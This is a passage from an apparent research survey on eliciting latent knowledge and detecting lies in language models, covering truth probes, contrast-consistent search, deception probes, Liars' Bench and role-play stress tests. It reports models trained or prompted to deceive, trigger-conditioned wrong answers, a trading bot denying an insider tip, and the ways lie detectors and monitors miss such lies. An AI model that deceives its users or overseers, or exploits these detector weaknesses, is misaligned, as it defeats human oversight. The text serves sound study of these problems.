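Implanting a false claim didn't always shift the probabilities of related claims much. After training on the baking documents, the smaller model's average probability rose by 0.53 for the target claims and by 0.27 for related claims. In the larger model, it rose by 0.38 for the target claims but hardly changed for related ones. Slocum and colleagues, by contrast, saw broad generalisation in behaviour, though they mostly used a much larger model. Statements with initial probabilities near 0 or 1 also shifted more than those in the middle, so a model's initial confidence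 about a related fact did not prevent that confidence from changing.

Sutradhar and Roger found a more specific side effect when they asked models whether various things were real or fictional. The trained models had mainly become more likely to rate unfamiliar things as real. The original Qwen3-8B gave invented entities, such as a mineral called orrenite, an average probability of 0.008 of being real. This rose to an average of 0.343 across 25 models after SDF on a single false claim, but only to 0.116 in the model trained to believe the tag. Confidence in real entities didn't fall in either case, and the models still recognised that famous inventions such as Hogwarts were fictional.

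## Recovering the stored answer when the context calls for a false one

A model that has learned that Paris is the capital of France may still answer "Lyon" because its prompt or its training calls for a false answer. Latent knowledge is information that a model holds but does not state. A probe could in principle recover "Paris" from the model's activations. It is hard to tell whether a probe has recovered the stored answer, especially on questions where nobody can check the answer another way.

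### Two reporters with the same training loss

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, posed the problem with an imaginary security system that guards a diamond. An AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system carries out the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. A sequence too complicated for people to follow might let a thief take the diamond while the camera still shows it in place. To get that video right, the AI must in some sense have predicted that someone would tamper with the camera, but the people watching see only a safe diamond.

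An obvious remedy is to add a second output that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", which Christiano and colleagues call a reporter. Developers could train it on simple cases, where people are confident about what happened, and hope that it still answers truthfully on complicated ones. But two kinds of reporter would do equally well in this training: a direct translator, which translates the predictor's representation of the situation into human terms, and a human simulator, which answers with whatever a person would conclude from the video.

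Whenever people judge a training case correctly, both reporters give the same answer, so their training loss is identical. They give different answers only when the video misleads people, which is when an honest answer matters most. Labelling errors give the human simulator the lower loss, because it reproduces people's mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe one plausible situation, however unlikely, in which it would produce the human simulator. Experiments can't show that a method meets this standard, but they can show which of two candidate signals a probe tends to pick up in practice.

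A truth probe faces the same difficulty when researchers fit it only on prompts that call for truthful answers:

| | Intended signal | Rival signal that fits the same data | Where the two differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter for the diamond | What the predictor has worked out | What a person would conclude from the video | The video misleads people |
| Truth probe | Whether the claim is true | The answer this context calls for | The context calls for a false answer |

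### Models that answer truthfully for Alice and falsely for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, deliberately built models in which the two signals differ. They finetuned eight open models, ranging from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets, which gave 96 "quirky" models. Each answers correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and makes a systematic error when it contains the name Bob.

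Bob's errors follow rules. For the sum 23 + 45, Bob accepts 78 instead of 68, because the rule raises the first digit by one. Bob says a city is in the northern hemisphere if its longitude is positive, meaning it lies east of Greenwich. Bob therefore agrees with Alice on some questions, so a probe can't recover the truth just by reversing Bob's answer.

The hemisphere questions also test stored knowledge, since the prompt gives only the city's name. The quirky models are therefore more relevant to the conflict between memory and context than stories about imaginary cups are, although some of the other datasets supply a text to read.

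Mallen and colleagues fitted probes on Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. They recognised that the fitting data left the target open, since a probe could learn either the correct answer or what the model was about to output. They measured the result with

share recovered = (AUROC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe fitted with true labels on Alice's prompts. The floor is the AUROC of a probe fitted to Bob's answers on Bob's prompts and scored against the truth. A share of 1 means that the probe being tested recovers the truth from Bob's prompts as well as the ceiling probe does from Alice's.

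The best method was logistic regression on contrast pairs, which uses activations from the same question with each of the two answers attached. It recovered 89% of the gap. In a harder test, the researchers fitted probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's. The same method reached an AUROC of 0.79, against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, recovering about 75% of the gap.

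These figures depend on the layer. Probe outputs usually matched the truth in the middle layers but sometimes matched Bob's answer in later ones. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe performed nearly as well on Alice's prompts as at the best layer, a rule that requires no labels for Bob. The truth could still be recovered from the final layer, where a probe fitted with true labels on Bob's own prompts had an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.867 for Alice's.

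The best method recovered 92% of the gap on the hemisphere questions, even though a model can work out whether a city lies east of Greenwich without considering its latitude. So the truth seems to survive even when Bob's answer doesn't depend on it, unlike in the sums, where it does. A remaining concern is that the finetuning was light and changed few of the model's weights, which left most of what the model had learned before intact. When the researchers finetuned all the weights instead, the share of the gap that the best method recovered in the harder test fell from 76% to 69%.

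Mallen and colleagues also trained detectors to flag prompts on which a model's internal activity looked unusual compared with Alice's easy questions. These detectors distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of about 0.94. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) later tried many more kinds of detector in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. Some did well on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. Even a detector that did would only flag unusual activity, without supplying the right answer.

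### The ally and the rival

Jayabahu's secret-bit game is a minimal case of this ambiguity. The system prompt might state that an access flag is set to 1, and the model should report that value truthfully to an ally but reverse it for a rival. Each prompt also sets a new code for the reply, such as K for 1 and L for 0, so a probe can't succeed by detecting which letter the model is about to write.

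| | Ally asks | Rival asks |
|---|---|---|
| True bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | 1 | 0 |
| Letter to write (K = 1, L = 0) | K | L |

Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B on a game, rewarding true answers to allies and false answers to rivals. After each of three training runs, the model answered falsely on every rival trial in the evaluation and truthfully on at least 99.8% of ally trials. Jayabahu then fitted a truth probe on ally trials, at the position just before the model's answer, and applied it to rival trials, where its average AUROC at the final layer was 0.006.

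It would be natural to conclude that training had taught the model to hide the truth or stop representing it. But on ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same number every time. Fitting a truth probe and fitting a prescribed-answer probe are therefore the same calculation, with the same resulting weights and scores. On rival trials the two labels are opposites. If s₁ is the score of a random rival trial whose true bit is 1, and s₀ is the score of one whose true bit is 0, then

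AUROC for the true bit = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀)

AUROC for the prescribed answer = P(s₀ > s₁) + ½ P(s₀ = s₁).

Every pair has one of the three outcomes, so the two AUROCs add up to 1. Suppose the test contains 75 rival trials of each kind, which makes 5,625 pairs. An AUROC of 0.006 means that the trial with true bit 1 scores higher in about 34 pairs and lower in the other 5,591, which is 0.994 of all pairs. The probe therefore detects the prescribed answer almost perfectly, even though it seems to fail completely at detecting the truth.

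This sum holds by arithmetic for any scores, so it is not evidence that the probe follows the prescribed answer. It is only a reason not to read the low score as a sign that information about the truth is missing. Ying and colleagues fitted a probe on the dishonest speaker's statements, where true statements count as lies, and it had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary truths. Reversed labels may also explain this result.

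The signal that an ally-fitted probe follows varies and has to be found by experiment. In Gemma, the probe still ranked rival trials correctly at layer 16 of 42. By layer 24 it had begun to do worse in two of the three runs, and in the third it fell from 0.354 at layer 26 to 0.008 at layer 27. Mallen and colleagues found the same pattern, in which the truth is easier to read from the middle layers and the output dominates later ones. The Gemma result is the closest thing to a replication of theirs.

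In two other models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the final-layer probe did not reverse, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. Jayabahu separated the trials by the true bit and found that each model gave rivals one fixed answer whatever the bit was. Because that answer was false about half the time by coincidence, the overall deception rate made both models seem to be lying to rivals that often. Across all the models, neither the deception rate nor the model's confidence in its answers predicted which probes would reverse.

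Jayabahu also compared models trained to deceive with models told to deceive in a prompt. So far, this game provides no good evidence that reward training hides the truth more deeply than an instruction does. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ally-fitted probe scored 0.000 after reward training and at least 0.985 when a prompt told the model to deceive rivals, but the instructed model also lied less often, answering falsely on only 73.5% of rival trials. In models from other families that always deceived rivals and never deceived allies, the probe scored 0.000 under both methods.

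### Fitting on both kinds of trial

To correct this, Jayabahu fits the probe on ally and rival trials together, labelling every trial with the true bit. The prescribed answer then differs from the label on every rival trial. On the same held-out rival trials where the ally-fitted probe scored 0.006, this mixed-context probe scored 1.000 in all three runs, reaching that score by layer 4 and keeping it through the last layer. Lampinen and colleagues also used a mixed-context fit, with a direction fitted partly on opposite-day answers.

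A linear probe can't recover the true bit by combining the prescribed answer with the speaker's role, without any record of the bit itself. The true bit is 1 when an ally should hear 1 or a rival should hear 0, and it is 0 when an ally should hear 0 or a rival should hear 1. Without a record of the bit, the probe's score for each case would be a contribution from the prescribed answer plus a contribution from the role. The two cases where the bit is 1 would then have the same total score as the two where it is 0, because each pair contains both answers and both roles. No threshold could therefore put the first pair above it and the second pair below.

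At the final layer in four of the reward-trained models, the directions of the mixed-context probe and the ally-fitted probe had cosines of 0.53 to 0.59. The mixed-context probe is therefore not the ally-fitted probe with its sign reversed, which would give a cosine of −1. The activations must therefore carry the true bit in a form that the ally-fitted probe didn't use in that layer.

### Two probes that pass the same check and disagree

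Researchers often fit a new probe for each prompt or model they want to compare. Jayabahu tested the effect of this using Llama-3.1-8B and 15 wordings of the instruction to lie to rivals, from a mild hint to an absolute demand. The model's weights did not change between wordings.

With a new probe fitted on ally trials for each wording, AUROCs on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. Two wordings made the model lie equally often, in about 80% of rival trials, but gave AUROCs of 0.998 and 0.080. These numbers make it look as if some wordings reverse the model's representation of truth.

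Jayabahu then applied the probe fitted on one reference wording, unchanged, to the other 14. Its AUROCs ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000. For the wording where the refitted probe had scored 0.080, this frozen probe scored 0.986 on the same trials. Both probes had classified every held-out ally trial correctly, so the usual check on held-out data did not distinguish them.

The activations did differ between wordings, and from layer 16 they differed more on rival trials than on ally trials. But most of the spread in the scores came from refitting the probe, since it nearly disappeared when the probe was frozen. A frozen probe can fail when the task changes, however. When Jayabahu took a mixed-context direction from the original game and applied it to a version in which the model has to infer the bit, the direction's AUROC fell as low as 0.282, even though probes refitted on the new version reached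 1.000. Reporting both frozen and refitted scores at least shows when a conclusion depends on which kind of probe is used.

### What the recovered bit tells us about stored knowledge

In the game, the truth differs from the required answer, but the context supplies both, so no stored fact is involved and the mixed-context probe may only be reading a copy of the prompt. The results from the quirky models are numerically weaker, but they are better evidence about what the weights store.

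The inferred-bit version partly addresses the worry about copying. A prompt might say that queue P holds 74 items and queue Q holds 21, and that the bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q. The model has to compare the numbers and apply the rule to find that the bit is 0. In Gemma, the mixed-context probe scored no better than chance up to layer 16 and later reached 1.000, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. The delay suggests that the model computes the bit partway through its layers. But the models played this version poorly. In a repeat with Gemma, the model lied to rivals in only 55% of trials and gave allies the right answer in 73%. For Qwen2.5-14B, the figures were 64% and 86%. Three attempts to train a model to play this version properly by reinforcement learning failed.

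Some of the mixed-context probe's improvement could come from extra data, since it was fitted on 700 examples and the ally-fitted probe on about 350. Jayabahu didn't compare the two using equal numbers of examples.

The steering results provide little evidence that the model uses the bit. Adding the mixed-context direction to the activations of the reward-trained Gemma model made at most 2 answers in 1,000 truthful. Jayabahu steered an instructed Gemma model and looked at rival trials whose true bit was 1. The share of truthful answers ranged from 37% to 52% when steering along the mixed-context direction, and from 16% to 93% along the ally-fitted direction. The ally-fitted direction is the worse truth probe but affected the answers far more, as we might expect if it lies closer to the signal for what to say. This interpretation is uncertain because Jayabahu applied the same push on every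 trial, which might only make the model favour answering "1".

### When "correct" and "what the model judges correct" are the same label

A probe that separates the truth from the prescribed answer can still confuse the truth with something else. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, studied a confusion that arises even when nobody asks the model to lie. A model usually judges its correct answers to be right and its incorrect ones to be wrong, so a probe fitted to correctness might be tracking the model's judgement of its answer.

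Lu had four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answer mathematics and film questions, then asked each model whether it believed its answer was correct. Lu fitted a difference-of-means probe on correctness in one subject and tested it in the other, using wrong answers that the model confidently endorsed and right answers that it confidently rejected. A probe for correctness should rank the rejected right answers higher. In all eight comparisons, the probe tended to rank the endorsed wrong answers higher, with AUROCs for this order between 0.567 and 0.874.

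This may not be a problem for recovering latent knowledge, since a probe for what the model takes to be true should reproduce its mistakes. But Lu measures the model's judgement by asking the model, and the signal might reflect fluency or commitment to an answer already given. A probe that only predicts what the model would say about its answer offers little protection against a model that says false things. Lu also selected confident disagreements, which are not typical of a model's answers.

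### Searching for truth without labels

All these methods need true labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed a method that works without them, called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

It starts with yes-or-no questions such as "Is Paris the capital of France?" and makes two texts from each, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". The most obvious difference between the two sets of activations is the final word, so the researchers subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". They then look for a linear probe p that makes the following loss small, averaged over the questions:

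loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

Here x⁺ is the activation for the text ending in "Yes" and x⁻ the one for "No". The first term is smallest when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always gives 0.5 also minimises this term, so the second term adds a penalty that shrinks as the lower of the two probabilities approaches 0. For example, probabilities of 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No" give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, whereas 0.5 for both gives 0.25.

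The loss is the same if the probe calls every true answer false and every false answer true. Burns and colleagues handled this in their tests by scoring the probe under whichever of the two interpretations was more accurate. They suggest that one could in principle use statements joined with "and" to determine the correct interpretation without labels.

Across ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after correcting for bias towards one answer. Logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7%. CCS also seemed to withstand a misleading context. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

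That last result doesn't establish that CCS recovers the truth when a context pushes the model towards falsehood. The wrong answers mostly didn't mislead the other models. Burns and colleagues also found that a prefix of correctly answered questions had much the same effect on the affected model, which suggests that the unfamiliar kind of prompt was the cause.

### Why consistency does not single out truth

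Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the CCS loss can't distinguish truth from any other yes-or-no property of the questions. Take any property h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question mentions France. Let a probe give the text ending in "Yes" a probability of h and the text ending in "No" a probability of 1 − h. The loss is then

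[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min{h, 1 − h}² = 0 + 0.

This is the lowest possible loss, yet the probe's output depends only on whether the question mentions France. The proof doesn't show that CCS will find such a probe, or even that a linear probe can express it. The probe CCS finds depends on which properties stand out in the activations, and Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments to see which properties it picks up.

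In the simplest experiment, the prompts contained film reviews, and each ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. With the random word present, CCS and two simpler label-free methods did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. The two simpler methods reliably sorted the prompts by the added word, and so did many of the CCS probes.

Farquhar and colleagues then replaced the random word with a statement that a character called Alice thinks the review is positive or negative. The methods picked up Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. This is close to the problem of falsity labels, because what the text asserts about a claim is just as consistent under negation as the claim's truth. They point out that the probes may have been detecting only whether the word given as Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt.

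A third experiment removed this shortcut. In its prompt, Alice gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. The prompt included worked examples but no opinion on the final question. Almost half of the CCS probes then predicted Alice's wrong answer about companies, though they differed from the rest only in their random starting weights. The two simpler methods still mostly gave the correct topic.

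*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) agrees that consistency under negation should hold for any two-valued property, and found that CCS doesn't reliably reach a good solution on some datasets. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that adding further requirements, such as consistency across "and" and "or", would be enough, because a capable model can represent what other people believe, and a person's beliefs can be about as consistent as the facts.

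The quirky models offer only limited support for CCS. Mallen and colleagues found that when they fitted it on Alice's easy questions, it rarely followed Bob's answers, but it recovered only 54% of the gap on Bob's hard questions. When they fitted it on all the examples, the share dropped to 15%. Varying the prompt wording also cut the share in Mistral 7B from 67% to roughly zero. Adding contexts that call for false answers helps a labelled probe because the labels rule out the rival signal. Without labels, the same examples may just add another prominent difference that CCS could pick up instead.

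Newer methods have the same problem. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that training without human labels can match or exceed training with them. Its method searches for labels that are mutually predictable and logically consistent. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that results like this come from datasets where nothing stands out more than truth. They tested a similar method that needs less compute, along with CCS and several others.

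When a prompt said that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, chosen at random, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution lowered accuracy by less than five points for most methods. When the prompt asked whether politicians' claims were factually correct, nearly every method produced labels that matched the claims' political leaning better than their accuracy. Combining many probes helped in some cases, but not reliably.

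### Where the true labels come from

Fitting a probe on mixed contexts works when someone knows the facts and can vary the answer the context calls for. This handles much of the problem with falsity labels. Suppose the prompts affirm and deny both right and wrong capitals, and the labels always match the facts. A probe that tracks whether the text affirms or denies a capital will then fit badly, and so will one that tracks the answer the prompt calls for.

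A developer worried that a model already deceives people may have no examples of the deception, because nobody has caught it. Telling the model to lie about known facts could supply substitutes. Jayabahu's matched comparisons give some hope that instructed and trained lying produce similar probe results, but the comparisons come from a game with one-letter answers.

True labels may also be missing for the questions that matter. The usual proposal is to fit the probe on easy questions and apply it to hard ones, as Mallen and colleagues did with reasonable success. Canavan and colleagues included a probe of this kind, fitted on comparisons between numbers, and found that prominent rival features interfered with it too. Neither team's main experiments fitted a labelled probe on easy questions in both truthful and untruthful contexts and then tested it on hard ones. That would be the obvious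 next test, because fitting in both contexts would remove the prescribed answer as a rival before the probe is applied to hard questions.

Even if it worked, it would leave the human simulator in place. Researchers can vary what a prompt demands, but they can only label answers according to their own beliefs. When those beliefs are right, the labels can't distinguish "true" from "what the labellers believe", and when they are wrong, the labels favour the belief. Questions that most people get wrong and experts get right can separate the truth from popular opinion, but no similar test can separate it from the best opinion available. This matters for the case Christiano and colleagues had in mind, a model that knows more than any expert. Farquhar and colleagues add that there is no settled procedure for establishing what a model knows, as opposed to what we think it knows. Canavan and colleagues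 warn that if a probe goes wrong on such questions, the failure may go unnoticed until it has serious consequences.

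## What lie detectors measure when the context supplies the falsehood

A lie is an assertion of something the speaker takes to be false, so a lie detector has to identify both what the model takes to be false and whether the model is asserting it. A probe may recover "Paris" from a model that has just written "Lyon", but that doesn't show the model is lying, because it could be quoting a confused traveller, continuing a story, or summarising a document that a user supplied.

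This definition excludes several kinds of false statement. A model that has wrongly stored Sydney as the capital of Australia makes an honest error when it answers "Sydney". One that writes "The traveller says the capital is Lyon" is reporting a claim, and one that writes a story in which Lyon is the capital isn't putting that forward as true. Statements based on false documents are harder to classify. Repeating a document's claim is a report if the user asked what the document says. If the user asked about the real France, it is a lie only if the model still takes the claim to be false, and a persuasive document might have changed what the model takes to be true.

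The table below combines the stored verdict on a sentence, the text's verdict on it, and whether the model asserts it. The last two columns show when two ideal detectors would raise an alarm, one whenever the stored verdict is "false" and the other whenever the text's verdict is "false".

| What the model writes | Stored verdict | Text's verdict | Asserted? | Lie? | Stored-verdict detector | Text-verdict detector |
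|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris", answering a plain question | True | True | Yes | No | – | – |
| "Paris", correcting a document that says Lyon | True | False | Yes | No | – | Alarm |
| "Lyon", repeating that document as fact | False | True | Yes | Yes, unless the document has convinced the model | Alarm | – |
| "Lyon", after a prompt that says Paris | False | False | Yes | Yes | Alarm | Alarm |
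| "Paris", quoted from an atlas | True | True | No | No | – | – |
| "Paris", as the traveller's line in the Lyon story | True | False | No | No | – | Alarm |
| "Lyon", as the narrator's line in that story | False | True | No | No | Alarm | – |
| "Lyon", quoted and labelled as an error | False | False | No | No | Alarm | Alarm |

The text-verdict detector misses the lie that repeats the document's falsehood and raises a false alarm when the model corrects the document. The stored-verdict detector catches both lies but also flags falsehoods from the narrator and in the labelled quotation. Even a perfect reading of stored knowledge wouldn't be enough to detect lies, because it doesn't show whether the model is asserting the sentence.

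Researchers also disagree about what "takes to be false" means for a model whose judgments change with context. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) requires the model to know that its statement is false in the context where it makes it. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) compares each statement with what the model says as its default assistant, even when it is playing someone else. After the chakras conversation, in which the truth signal reversed, Gemma's wrong answers would be lies by the second standard but perhaps not by the first.

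### Mismatches that are not lies

Early research found that probes were sometimes right when the model's own answer was wrong, and some researchers likened this to lying. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) tested the analogy by comparing the answers of two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, with those of linear probes on three sets of questions.

"Cognitive Dissonance" sorts mismatches between a model's answers and a probe of its internal representations into three types. In confabulation, the model gives a confident wrong answer while the probe is uncertain. In heterogeneity, the probe and the model each do better on different questions. The paper puts "deception" in quotation marks and reserves it for cases where both are confident and only the probe is right. These cases were common in only one dataset, where the probe also made many errors.

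Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration, meaning that their confidence more closely matched how often they were right. The models' answers also contained information that the probes missed. On science questions, GPT-J's answers were 84.1% accurate and the probe was 88.6% accurate, but a weighted average of their probabilities reached 90.5%. If the model had been concealing what the probe detected, its answers should have added little. The study shows that a mismatch between a probe and an answer is weak evidence of lying on its own. It can't be used to estimate how often modern models lie, because nobody had given these models a reason to.

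### Probes for falsehood and probes for deception

Unlike a truth probe, a deception probe is trained on situations labelled honest or deceptive, and a deceptive situation doesn't have to contain a false statement. The best-known deception probes come from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025).

According to Von Klinski and colleagues, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained one lie-detection probe on true scientific facts, placing each fact once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest. They then fitted a logistic regression to the activations over the fact, leaving out its last five tokens. Because the facts are true under both instructions, the labels distinguish only the instructions and contain no information about whether a statement is false. A second probe used short role-plays in which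 a character has a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone.

Jayabahu gives the AUROCs on held-out deception as 0.96 to 0.999, and Cooney and colleagues say the reported detection rate was at least 96% with a false-alarm rate of 1%. When they repeated the work, however, they could reproduce that detection rate only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The method averages a response's token scores and should set the threshold so that 1% of honest responses exceed it. The code instead took the 99th percentile of the pooled individual token scores. With the threshold corrected, detection on the role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%. Since the correction made the threshold stricter, the original one must have flagged more than 1% of honest responses. The mistake doesn't affect the AUROCs.

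Labelling by instruction also assumes that the model obeys. If a model lies with frequency d_h under the honest instruction and d_d under the deceptive one, and both are equally common, Jayabahu shows that "told to deceive" agrees with "lied" in a share of cases equal to

½ [(1 − d_h) + d_d].

A model that never lies under the first instruction and lies 70% of the time under the second would give 85% agreement. Jayabahu also inserted responses that stated no value for the secret bit, so they could not be lies about it. Probes still separated the two instructions.

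Some models obey an instruction to lie far more often than others. When Long and colleagues switched from a truthful instruction to a deceptive one, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on simple affirmative statements fell from 97% to 10%, while Mistral-7B's fell only from 96% to 92%. Counting every answer under the deceptive instruction as a lie would therefore mislabel most of Mistral's answers.

Long and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders to find which features of Llama's and Gemma's activations changed with the instructions. In Llama, the average features under truthful and neutral instructions were nearly the same, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. Under the deceptive instruction they shifted sharply, mostly between layers 10 and 16, even for statements whose truth wasn't visible in a simple plot of the activations. The change could be a sign of lying, but it could also come from the words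 "dishonest", "deceptive" and "incorrectly" in the deceptive prompt. A prompt that contains the same words but asks for a correct answer would be a useful control.

### What Liars' Bench tests

A detector that has learned to recognise instructions to deceive should struggle when no one gives such an instruction. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 72,863 lies and honest responses that four open models produced themselves. According to Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, the benchmark takes a model's belief to be what it consistently asserts when it has no pressure to lie. Six of its seven settings are:

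| Setting | The false statement | What prompts it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | Whether a simple claim is correct | A system prompt that tells the model to deceive |
| Insider trading | A denial of having used a tip | A role as a trading bot, questioned by its manager |
| Harm pressure, choice | A wrong multiple-choice answer | A user who would put the right answer to harmful use |
| Harm pressure, knowledge report | "I do not know the answer" | A hazardous question |
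| Gender secret | A denial of knowing the user's gender | Finetuning |
| Soft trigger | A wrong answer about a passage | Finetuning to respond to certain openings |

The seventh is a persuasion game. The soft triggers in *Telling FIBS* (2026) include a formal greeting and a male first name.

With a threshold that flags 1% of answers to ordinary requests, probes trained on pairs of honest and dishonest instructions did little better than chance in most settings. A language model that reads the transcript was the strongest detector overall, but it couldn't catch the lies in the knowledge report, where the same sentence can be a lie or an honest answer depending on the answering model's knowledge. Of the benchmark's own detectors, only a probe trained on examples from the benchmark succeeded there.

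Al Zami and colleagues examined this setting in Llama-3.3-70B. The benchmark's instruction-trained probe, at layer 20, had an AUROC of 0.12. A probe trained the same way at layer 40 had an AUROC of 0.936 and ranked the lies above most honest answers, but all 139 lies scored too low to be flagged at the 1% threshold.

Even the ranking may depend little on what the model knows. Most of the honest answers claim to know the answer, whereas 125 of the 139 lies deny knowing it, so checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916. One direction that Al Zami and colleagues built from role-play flagged 88% of the lies and none of the honest claims to know, but it also flagged 95% of the honest denials. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) was still 0.91 because only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers were denials.

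To remove wording as a clue, they kept only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." On these replies, their three main role-play directions did no better than the best random directions. They built another direction from questions the model could answer and questions nobody could, such as unrecorded details of real places, and wrote the same denial after each one. This direction had an AUROC of 0.793 in Llama and 0.840 in Mistral, above the upper ends of the ranges for random directions, which were 0.733 and 0.755. It narrowly exceeded the random range in Qwen and did not exceed it in Gemma, for which there were only 34 lies.

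This is fairly direct evidence that stored knowledge can affect a lie detector's score when the model's words are held fixed. But the questions differed, so topic could explain part of the result. The direction is also far from a working detector. When the cutoff for each dataset was set to flag 1% of that dataset's honest answers, the direction caught an average of 21% of Llama's lies, and the best direction or probe in that comparison caught 47%.

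### The label requires knowing the belief

Every score above depends on the lies being labelled correctly. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that researchers often can't do this, because labelling a statement a lie is partly a claim about what the model believes. Asking the model doesn't help if it is maintaining a lie. Researchers have to infer its belief from what it says in other contexts, but the change of context may have changed the belief.

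In one test, the researchers told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini then claimed to be Qwen, which looks like a lie, but it was very hard to talk out of the claim. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. In other prompts, from a dishonesty benchmark called MASK, Gemini played characters such as a secret agent hiding a security breach. It nearly always dropped these roles when told to stop role-playing. The researchers conclude that the Qwen prompt may have changed what the model believed about itself, whereas it seemed to treat the MASK prompts as fiction.

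Some false answers aren't meant to mislead anyone. In an early version of the harm-pressure test, Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and immediately explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. Other false answers may be closer to reflexes than to deliberate deception, such as those from a model finetuned to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice.

Detecting known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent avoids some of these problems, since no one has to establish intent. It still requires knowing what the model internally represents as true. For instance, training a model to answer wrongly after a trigger might lead it to treat the trigger as changing which answer is right.

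A model's written reasoning can provide labels when the model states its belief there outright. Cooney and colleagues used such labels to reply to the objection. They trained 13 models with hidden beliefs or aims and kept only responses whose reasoning showed the relevant belief. Some of the models believe the user is female but deny knowing the user's gender. To check that these models had learned the belief and not just the denial, they gave them tasks such as translating a first-person sentence into French, where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The models based on Qwen 3.6 27B used the trained gender in 78% of cases.

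Detectors did much worse on these models trained to lie than on the same base models when prompted to lie. The median balanced accuracy of a probe like Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' fell from 0.85 to 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. For a probe on the model's answer to "Did you lie?", it fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A separate language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning.

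Training isn't the only cause of the drop. The first probe was still at chance on an ordinary model that was only prompted to keep the gender secret, so it apparently doesn't detect this kind of lie. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted model, which suggests that training caused that probe's decline.

Cooney and colleagues acknowledge a circularity in their reply. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection, so their tests contain only lies that someone could already detect. They conclude that detectors might contribute to a wider audit of a model but can't yet support confident claims about its beliefs.

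They also question some of the labels in Liars' Bench. A model without safety refusals disagreed with the answer key for 34% of Llama's supposed lies in the multiple-choice harm setting, and for 13% of its honest answers. An answer can still be a lie when the key is wrong, because lying depends on whether the model contradicted its own belief. But a wrong key makes it more likely that the model was unsure and had no settled belief to contradict.

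### Role-play as a test of what probes track

Von Klinski and colleagues judge every statement by the default assistant's answers, so they don't need to settle what a character believes. They had three models answer factual questions both as the assistant and as one of 15 characters, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from *1984*. The models wrote all 8,916 responses themselves, unlike the statements in the study of Darwin.

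In the first test, every true answer follows the ordinary assistant prompt and every false one follows a character prompt, so a probe can succeed by recognising the prompt. In the second, true and false answers follow the same character prompt. A further test separates truth from obedience. The instruction is to give the answer to a sum in square brackets, and the test pairs a correct answer in the wrong brackets with an incorrect answer in square brackets. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

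| What the probe was trained on | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt's information | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
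| True and false statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same statements, plus questions that demand a wrong answer | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

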